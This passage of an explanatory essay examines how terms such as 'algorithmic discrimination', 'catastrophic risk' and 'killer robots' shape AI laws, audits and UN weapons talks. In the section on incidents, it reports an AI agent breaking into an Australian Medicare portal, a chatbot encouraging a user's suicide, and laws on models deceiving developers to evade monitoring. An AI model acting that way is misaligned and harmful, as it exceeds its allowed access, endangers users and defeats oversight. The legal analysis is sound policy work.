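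Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected to the defence partnership and argued that using the most advanced models in national security work creates its own security risks because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

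Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that a system is trustworthy). That answers the charge that the government had abandoned the subject. It is a weaker answer to the worry about the newest models, because the institute had technical staff and working relationships with the companies that build them, and a funding competition does not replace either.

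On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which removed "safety" from the name without adding "security". Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that these standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which limits he meant, because the old institute worked through guidelines and voluntary agreements and had no regulatory power.

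Unlike the British press release, the American one does not name a harm that staff would stop studying. It says that in testing for national security risks CAISI will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude the more speculative dangers of AI, which nobody can yet demonstrate. But CAISI kept much of the earlier testing. Under its old name, the institute had set up a taskforce on national security tests with departments including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a notice from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the change as the same core mission "under a new name".

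The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI, which tests AI products for danger, to also look for backdoors in rival countries' AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore now has to argue against other countries' rules for the kinds of products it tests.

In both countries, ministers chose the new name to announce new priorities they had already set, so the renaming is better evidence of a political decision than of the effect of words.

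### "Algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI, and the law centres on one named harm, "algorithmic discrimination". *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defines this as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their age, disability, race, religion, sex, limited proficiency in English or another protected characteristic.

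"Impact" is the more contentious word. A lender's software may never see an applicant's race and still reject far more Black applicants than white ones, for example because it relies on where people live. Lawyers call this disparate impact, whether or not anyone intended it.

The act applied to "high-risk" systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. Companies that built or used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess each system's impact at least once a year. Developers had 90 days to tell the attorney general and their customers after discovering that a system had probably caused such discrimination.

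The word "discrimination" limited the duty of care. If an insurer's software had refused valid claims from every group at the same rate, it would have harmed many people without discriminating against any of them, and the duty would not have applied. Those customers would still have had a right to reasons, a chance to correct their data and an appeal.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026, and the federal government moved to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department said developers would have to discriminate by race and sex to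 comply. The department seems to assume that a company can even out results between groups only by taking group membership into account.

A defender of the act could reply that its definition covered only "unlawful" impact, so it required companies to watch for results that other laws already forbade. The diversity exemption was also narrower than the department's description suggests. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and did not mention choosing among people in it. The department could still object that recruiting from one race more than another treats people differently.

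The department's press release puts "algorithmic discrimination" in quotation marks and calls it "so-called", but the department's legal argument is about the definition and would be just as strong if Colorado had called the same thing "unfair automated decisions".

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI act on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The legislature replaced the act before the court decided the case, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14 (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination".

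| | 2024 act (never took effect) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | "Algorithmic discrimination" | None |
| Technology | AI systems that infer from inputs how to produce outputs | Any technology that uses computation on personal data to help decide something about a person |
| Role in the decision | A "substantial factor" | "Materially influence": a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome |
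| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, with yearly assessments | None beyond existing law |
| Duty to report discrimination | Within 90 days | None |
| After a bad decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |

The new act covers more kinds of technology than the old one, since even a simple scoring formula that people wouldn't normally call AI could qualify, but it drops decisions about legal services. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that legislators were far from gutting the earlier protections and that the new act reaches more financial and healthcare firms. The healthcare claim needs qualifying, because the act exempts organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law from most of its duties, except those on employment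 decisions and some notices to patients.

Discrimination by software is still illegal in Colorado. The new act confirms that people can sue developers and users under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and it voids contracts in which one company agrees to bear the other's liability. Goodwin thinks this may push companies to keep doing the checks the law no longer requires.

The two acts differ in who has to find the discrimination. The 2024 act required companies to look for it. Under the 2026 act, a rejected applicant learns that software influenced the decision, and may ask what kinds of data it used and request a human reviewer. This would not tell a woman how the software treats women in general, and she would usually need figures on many applicants to show disparate impact. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, usually after giving the company 60 days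 to fix the problem. For the first year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

Pressure to rewrite the act began well before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit probably hastened the change. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, notes that Polis signed the original with "reservations" and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The word "discrimination" may have made the act a more attractive target for a federal government hostile to diversity programmes, but companies also had plenty of reasons to dislike the yearly assessments.

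### A hiring law that lets employers decide whether it applies

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so its results cannot be measured. New York City's hiring law, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), has been in force since July 2023. It requires employers to commission a yearly "bias audit" of any "automated employment decision tool" used to screen candidates, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The law's reach has depended on the definition of "automated employment decision tool".

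The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest one. In an example from the city's rule, the tool selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%, and 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0%. The "impact ratio" for Black men is 42.0 divided by 52.2, or about 0.81. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 without violating it, though the employer might well be violating other discrimination laws.

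The word "bias" also makes the audit sound broader than it is. The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability. The study *Null Compliance* (2024) therefore uses "disparate impact audit" instead.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rule limited that phrase to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one company gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%. The law does not cover that use. A second company that uses the same software but reverses the weights needs an audit. A candidate who applied to both could not tell why only one had published figures.

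For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers without an audit report were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may not have heard of the law, and some may have decided that their tool did not count. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers who comply.

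Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that good, but employers with lower ratios had the most reason to decide that the law did not cover them or to keep their audits private. Penalties are at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The city did little to check employers' decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. When the auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which may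 be one reason the city had received very few complaints. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the responsible department knew it lacked technical expertise but did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help deciding whether the law covered a tool.

The narrow definition and the weak enforcement made each other worse, because an inspector who can see only a company's website can't tell how much weight its managers give a score. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

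Other states have since written broader laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, however much weight they give its output. Its definition of AI includes generative AI, so an employer who sorts applications with a general chatbot could be covered. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, applies to tools whose output is a substantial factor in a decision, so it should cover the company that gives the score 40% of the weight. Connecticut does not require audits, but a court may consider a company's testing when judging a discrimination claim.

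### Catastrophes and incidents

California's and New York's laws on the most powerful AI models address a harm other than bias and discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) with the many state laws and bills on those subjects. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first and took effect in January 2026.

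SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

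The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the sponsor accepted much of California's wording in a compromise but kept several of his own provisions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Because its negotiators copied California's definition, New York adopted a graver term and a lower casualty threshold at the same time.

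Both laws apply to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that only the largest training runs reach. Some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which has a lower threshold than "catastrophic risk". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of control of a model, if either kills or physically injures even one person. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, when this happens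 outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

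| Term | Least harm that counts | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" (California, New York) | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | None: developers assess the risk and publish plans for managing it |
| "Critical safety incident" (California; New York has the same term) | One injury in some cases, and none if a model deceives its developer in the way described | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |
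| "Serious incident" (EU) | One death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | High-risk systems: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Largest general models: "without undue delay" |

The EU's term is by far the broadest, but the duty to report applies only to suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, and to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk.

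### Three events under these terms

Suppose a hiring program rejects women much more often than equally qualified men. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would impose no duty in this case, even if the program runs on one of the largest models, because it hasn't physically hurt anybody and discrimination isn't among the harms those laws list. In the EU the same event could count as a serious incident, since EU law prohibits sex discrimination in employment. The supplier would have to report it within 15 days, though the EU has postponed its rules for such high-risk systems until December 2027. From January 2027 an employer in Colorado will have to tell the rejected women that software influenced the decision. An employer in New York City needs an audit if it gives the software enough weight.

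The June 2026 breach of a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is closer to what the Californian legislators had in mind. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the portal. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

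SB 53 lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but minor effects fall far below its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model must be reported only if somebody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the breach if the agent had also deceived the company to get round its monitoring, and if that deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in alone does not meet that test. SB 53 therefore probably required no report within 15 days, and any report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to Canberra. In the EU, an intrusion with minor effects would not obviously be a "serious incident". However, a code of practice for developers of the largest models asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, so the answer is less certain for companies that signed it.

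In the last event, a man talks to a chatbot for months about wanting to die, the chatbot encourages him, and he kills himself. Families have sued over deaths that they attribute to chatbots. One death is too few to count as a catastrophe under SB 53. A lawyer might argue that the developer had lost control of the model, in which case a single death would be enough, but that description doesn't fit a chatbot well when it is answering its user in the ordinary way. Under the EU Act, a death that an AI system indirectly led to is a serious incident. If the chatbot runs on one of the largest models, the model's developer should report the death to the European Commission's AI Office. If a small company built the same sort of chatbot on a small model, the death would meet the same definition, but probably nobody would have to report it, because ordinary chatbots aren't high-risk systems.

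| Event | SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring program | No duty | Supplier reports, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Medicare breach | Probably no duty | Probably no duty under the Act itself |
| Suicide after chatbot encouragement | Probably no duty | Developer reports if the model is one of the largest |

### Focus and coverage

Supporters of narrow terms can argue that a regulator with a small staff has to choose which harms to address. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute when it took its new name, said it had focused on security from the start and had built a team to evaluate serious risks to the public. Testers can check whether a model helps with a nerve agent more easily than whether it is fair, because people disagree about what "fair" means. Companies also benefit from knowing exactly when they must report. A supplier that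 must report any breach of fundamental-rights law has to decide whether it has broken that law, often before any court has considered the question. Some would report everything to be safe, and others would persuade themselves that there was nothing to report, much as employers in New York City could.

Laws written in narrow terms may also be easier to keep. California's and New York's catastrophe laws are still on the books, while Colorado replaced its discrimination law before it took effect. But the catastrophe laws apply to only a handful of very large developers. Colorado's law would have affected every sizeable employer, bank and landlord in the state that used the software it covered, so it was bound to draw more opposition.

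Critics have a strong case against the thresholds, because some harms never occur as one large event. The Californian definition counts deaths and injuries "from a single incident". If sixty users of one chatbot killed themselves over a year, the deaths would count as sixty separate incidents. Discrimination also builds up through thousands of separate rejections that don't look like emergencies individually.

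A narrow name does less harm when another law covers what it leaves out. California has a separate law on companion chatbots, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and lets injured users sue. It therefore matters less that SB 53 leaves out a single suicide. In Colorado, older discrimination laws still cover biased hiring software, but they are weaker without a duty on companies to check for bias.

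The Medicare breach is harder to excuse, because it involved the kind of conduct that SB 53 lists and was not reported to the government concerned for about three months. Legislators could fix this without a broader name by requiring reports based on the type of conduct, whatever the damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason, since the next incident may be an accident. SB 53 and the RAISE Act take a small step in this direction by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. These are due every three months by default, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains for New York. Requiring reports of every unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent would produce many more documents, and the offices that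 receive them would need enough staff to read them.

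## "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

For more than ten years, diplomats have discussed rules for weapons that choose their own targets. They call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but for most of that time campaigners have called them "killer robots". It is one of the few campaign names that a researcher has tested on the public against a duller alternative.

### Why campaigners chose the name

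In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. The following spring it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist who studies humanitarian campaigns, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that, judging by her conversations with people in the movement, the label was "always more about engaging the media". Her evidence is second-hand, but the motive is plausible, because "killer robots" fits in a headline without the explanation that "lethal autonomous weapons systems" needs.

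Gregory McNeal, writing in Forbes, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" to simplify a complex subject. A reader of Carpenter's post worried instead that opponents could use the phrase "killer robots" to make a serious concern look silly, because it reminds people of the *Terminator* films. Both complaints assume that the name changes how people feel about the weapons.

The campaign has changed its arguments more than its name. In 2013 Carpenter described campaigners as trying to stop a technology that was probably coming but did not yet exist. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, Stop Killer Robots now asks for new international law to ensure human control over force. The site also has pages on racial bias, gender and "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology reduces the value of people. In November 2026 the campaign's director, Nicole van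 Rooijen, said that armies were already using the technology, including "AI in the targeting cycle", which is software rather than a robot.

### Carpenter's test

Carpenter pointed out that McNeal's criticism depended on a factual claim, that calling these weapons killer robots makes people more afraid of them. In 2013 she tested the claim with two questions in a survey of 1,000 Americans, whom YouGov had matched to the population on age, race, income, education, politics and other characteristics.

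The first question was how people felt about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half the sample read a version in dry military language about "robotic weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots", a phrase that suggests soldiers more than equipment. The second question was about the campaign for a ban. Half read its name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", and half read about a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons. "Killer robots" therefore appeared only in the question about the campaign, and the main question about the weapons tested two slightly milder terms.

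Carpenter reported the overall results in an earlier post on Duck of Minerva. About 55% of the sample opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% of the sample did so strongly. Another 26% favoured them, and 18% were not sure. A majority, 53%, supported the campaign for a ban. Changing the words changed both answers only slightly, within the margin of error.

She also asked people to explain their answers. In the half of the data she had coded, supporters most often said that the weapons would protect American troops. Many undecided people leaned towards caution, and one mentioned "the terminator in real life", thinking of the film without being prompted by the campaign's name. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, although a sample of 1,000 Americans contains very few of them.

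The test can rule out a large effect of the wording but not a small one. With two groups of 500 and 55% opposed, the standard error of the difference between the groups is the square root of (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500), or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6 points. So even if the two groups gave identical answers, the livelier wording could still have raised or lowered opposition by up to 6 points. A survey of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which is nearly 9 points.

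| True effect of the wording | Chance that a survey of this size detects it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | About 1 in 6 |
| 6 points | About 1 in 2 |
| 9 points | About 4 in 5 |

Carpenter would have needed about 4,300 people in each group to detect a 3-point effect four times out of five. These figures assume a simple random sample, so the real margins were probably a little wider. In the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, hopeful and frightening sentences about AI produced a gap equivalent to roughly 7 or 8 points on a question like this one. Carpenter's survey would have missed an effect of that size about a third of the time.

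The same arithmetic supports her main conclusion that campaigners were channelling public concern about these weapons, not manufacturing it. If the livelier wording did add 6 points, opposition would have been about 58% with it and 52% without it, so about half of Americans would still have opposed the weapons after reading the dry version.

Two features of the design make the result harder to apply to the campaign. People had already read about machines that decide whom to kill before they reached the second question, so the word "killer" may have added little, whereas somebody who sees only a headline doesn't get that description. The two versions of the second question differed in content as well as name, since "ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" states a policy and "Stop Killer Robots" is a slogan. The average could also hide opposing effects if the name frightened some people and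 amused others.

### Facts that change opinion

Public opinion has unusual legal importance here because of the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of the public conscience". *Losing Humanity* cited the clause, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, repeats it. If most people find a weapon abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the law already counts against it. A name that increased public revulsion would then indirectly strengthen the legal case against the weapon.

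Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, questioned this use of polls in the journal *Research & Politics*. When he asked a version of Carpenter's question with no added context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when he gave other participants a scenario in which the weapons would protect American troops, or told them that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives. He concluded that it was "too early" to argue from public opposition that the weapons violate the public conscience.

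Carpenter replied in a third post on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had tested only facts that favoured the weapons. He had not asked people to imagine robots malfunctioning or killing civilians, both of which worried people in her own survey. She also argued that conscience restrains people when a forbidden act would be useful, so telling them that a weapon is useful and seeing them drop their objections does not measure conscience. She compared this with asking about torture after describing a ticking bomb.

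Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons, and Horowitz wanted to see how firm that opposition was, so he left out conditions in which the weapons performed worse. He added that few people have settled views on the subject, so how politicians and campaigners present it will shape public opinion. Some of the opposition Carpenter found may have been to weapons in general, since her survey did not compare autonomous weapons with ordinary ones.

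Carpenter has the stronger argument about the Martens clause, because a one-sided set of scenarios can't show where opinion would settle after people heard arguments from both sides. But Horowitz did show that opposition depends partly on what people believe the weapons will do. His result is compatible with Carpenter's wording test, because he changed the facts he gave people while she changed only the words.

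*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 survey experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, used a large American sample to test three common worries about autonomous weapons: that they are prone to accidents, that nobody would be responsible for what they did, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems operated by humans. There was limited evidence that concern about dignity increased opposition. If that is right, campaigners would do better to describe a mistake than to choose a more alarming name, although an army that could show its weapons made fewer mistakes might win back much of the public's support.

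### Three definitions

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW does not define "killer robot", and delegates have had several competing definitions of "autonomous weapon" to choose from.

The most common definition of autonomous weapons comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes the 2023 version, which covers a weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 wording was "human operator", but the change doesn't let a computer supervise, because the newer directive defines an operator as a person.

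The directive also has a category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons more simply, as any weapon system that selects and engages targets without human intervention.

The UN experts adopted their definition on September 4, 2026, in paragraph 25 of their final report. It covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without its human operator stepping in. The set must be able to do this "in a way that results in loss of life".

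The condition about loss of life is new. It was not in the main sentence of the December 2025 draft or the chair's draft of June 2026, and the American and Red Cross definitions have nothing like it. The most likely source is the word "lethal" in the official name of the subject, which made the condition easy to request. Governments that wanted a narrower text also had other reasons to request it. Read literally, the condition excludes systems that can only destroy unmanned equipment, though nearly all explosive weapons can kill someone.

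The chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to stop delegates from reading the text too narrowly. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on a system's intended purpose or primary function. He also explained that a human choice takes a system out of the definition only if it is specific enough. An officer who picks out a particular enemy formation has chosen a specific group of targets, but one who picks a class of target and leaves the system to decide which objects belong to it has not.

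The phrase "operating together" may have widened the definition. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", and the chair said the new phrase means the same. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Aurel Sari, a law professor at Exeter, gives reasons to doubt this. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they could be said to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second confirm it and a weapon elsewhere fire, in a combination that changes from hour to hour. If operating together is enough, equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon might need the legal review that the laws of war require for new weapons.

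### A gun, a drone and a computer program

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to defend ships, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit them, with no input from an operator during the engagement. It clearly meets the American and Red Cross definitions. It mostly shoots at missiles, but it can also fire at crewed aircraft, so it is probably a lethal autonomous weapon system under the UN definition too, which depends on capability. Few people who sign a petition against killer robots probably have a ship's defensive gun in mind.

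The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, which may well kill the radar's crew. When it searches for any radar in the area, it meets all three definitions, because it selects the specific target from a class that a person chose.

A munition that an operator sends against one particular target is harder to classify. It would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive if it is meant only for targets that an operator has selected. The Red Cross definition would not cover it, since a human selected the target. The UN definition probably wouldn't either, but it is unclear whether that definition covers a munition that can also search by itself. The chair's remark about capability suggests that it does, even when an operator chooses the target, while his remark about specific groups of targets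 suggests that it doesn't.

Armies also use AI programs that analyse intelligence and recommend people or buildings to attack. Israel has reportedly done so in Gaza. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, judged that an earlier UN draft would not cover such programs. Sari explains that most lawyers would agree, because the programs inform decisions to use force but don't apply force themselves. An officer who approves each recommendation has intervened, even if he takes only a few seconds, because none of the definitions specifies how much thought an intervention requires.

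| System | US directive | Red Cross | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun defending a ship | Autonomous | Covered | Probably covered: it can hit crewed aircraft |
| Harpy searching for any radar | Autonomous | Covered | Covered |
| Munition sent at one target that a person chose | Semi-autonomous | Not covered | Probably not, but unclear if it can also search by itself |
| Program that recommends targets to an officer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless it feeds a weapon that fires without a person |

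The phrase "operating together" creates an exception to the last cell. If an army connects the program directly to armed drones and removes the officer, the program becomes a component of an autonomous weapon.

Meeting the UN definition doesn't make a weapon illegal. The experts' drafts would prohibit weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and would ask for human judgement and control over the rest. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the summer draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a rule from earlier drafts that allowed armies to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The Phalanx and the Harpy could stay in service under that rule. Without the rule, the ICRC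 argued, a machine might use outdated information to attack a civilian bus that had carried soldiers but gone back to carrying passengers.

### The November 2026 conference

The expert group recommended its text to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. At a preparatory meeting that September, the Austrian delegate said a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said at the same meeting that existing law was enough and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

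The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 countries can block a decision, and the United States and Russia opposed treaty negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that delegates instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign had counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

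In the final hours, delegates argued hard about the draft's wording, but not about the name of the weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting for a newsletter published by Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty. A majority had begun the week by backing negotiations on a legally binding protocol. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

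The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate.

Each of these words had legal consequences. A mandate to negotiate a protocol commits governments to working on a treaty, while a mandate to elaborate an instrument could end in a voluntary code. The United States and Russia also objected for reasons unrelated to what the public calls the weapons. Both have large arms industries and armies that want the technology, and the United States said it preferred voluntary norms. Turkey joined the September consensus but insisted that the text create no new obligations and never become the basis for a treaty. These governments would probably have behaved the same way if the campaign had chosen a blander name.

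### What the name won

The name "killer robots" has lasted best in the press. When the experts agreed on their definition, AFP explained in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that critics call the weapons "killer robots". Two months later, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA used the phrase without attribution in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners still use it too, as in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The campaigners originally aimed to interest the media, and their slogan is still in the news after thirteen years.

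Carpenter thought that the name had affected coverage, but her survey didn't measure that. Armies began to use such weapons in wars during the same years, which would have interested reporters anyway. A researcher could compare the number of stories about this campaign with the number about a weapons campaign with a plainer name and a similar budget, though a fair match would be hard to find.

There is little sign that the name "killer robots" changed public opinion. Carpenter found that most people opposed the weapons within months of the campaign's launch, before the phrase had much time to spread, and people who read drier wording also opposed them.

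The name also doesn't seem to have influenced the scope of the UN definition, which includes a defensive gun and probably leaves out software that recommends whom to kill. Another of the campaigners' phrases, "human control", did get into the negotiators' drafts, which call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The campaign wasn't solely responsible for this, because the Red Cross and many governments had also argued for the idea. Turkey has already said on record that the phrase adds nothing to existing law, and Russia wants each country to decide what form the control should take.

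The name "killer robots" may be least useful for describing targeting programs. A person who pictures a robot with a gun has no reason to think of a list of names on an officer's screen. The campaign now talks about AI in the targeting cycle, but each time it has to explain why a campaign against robots is concerned with a program that doesn't fire weapons.

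## Names and the treatment of victims

Campaigners against image abuse hope that a name will help a victim see that somebody has wronged her, and discourage police officers, friends and employers from blaming her. Campaigners chose "killer robots", by contrast, to catch the attention of people who would probably never meet one. Two older theories, one from the sociology of law and one from philosophy, explain how a name might help victims in these ways.

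### Naming, blaming and claiming

Most people who suffer a wrong never complain about it to anyone. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), the American legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps that lead to a dispute. In "naming", a person recognises that an experience has injured her. In "blaming", she holds someone else responsible, which turns the injury into a grievance. In "claiming", she takes the grievance to them and asks for a remedy. If they refuse, there is a dispute.

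The article's best-known example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation had taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. No one could claim compensation until they stopped taking it for granted. "Naming" here means a change in how people see their own lives, which a public word can help bring about but doesn't guarantee.

A student may discover that somebody has put her face on a naked body and sent the picture around her university. She may think of it as a nasty joke, or tell herself that nothing has really happened to her because the body isn't hers. She is more likely to count it as an injury if she has heard other people call this abuse, but the name can't help her until she knows the picture exists.

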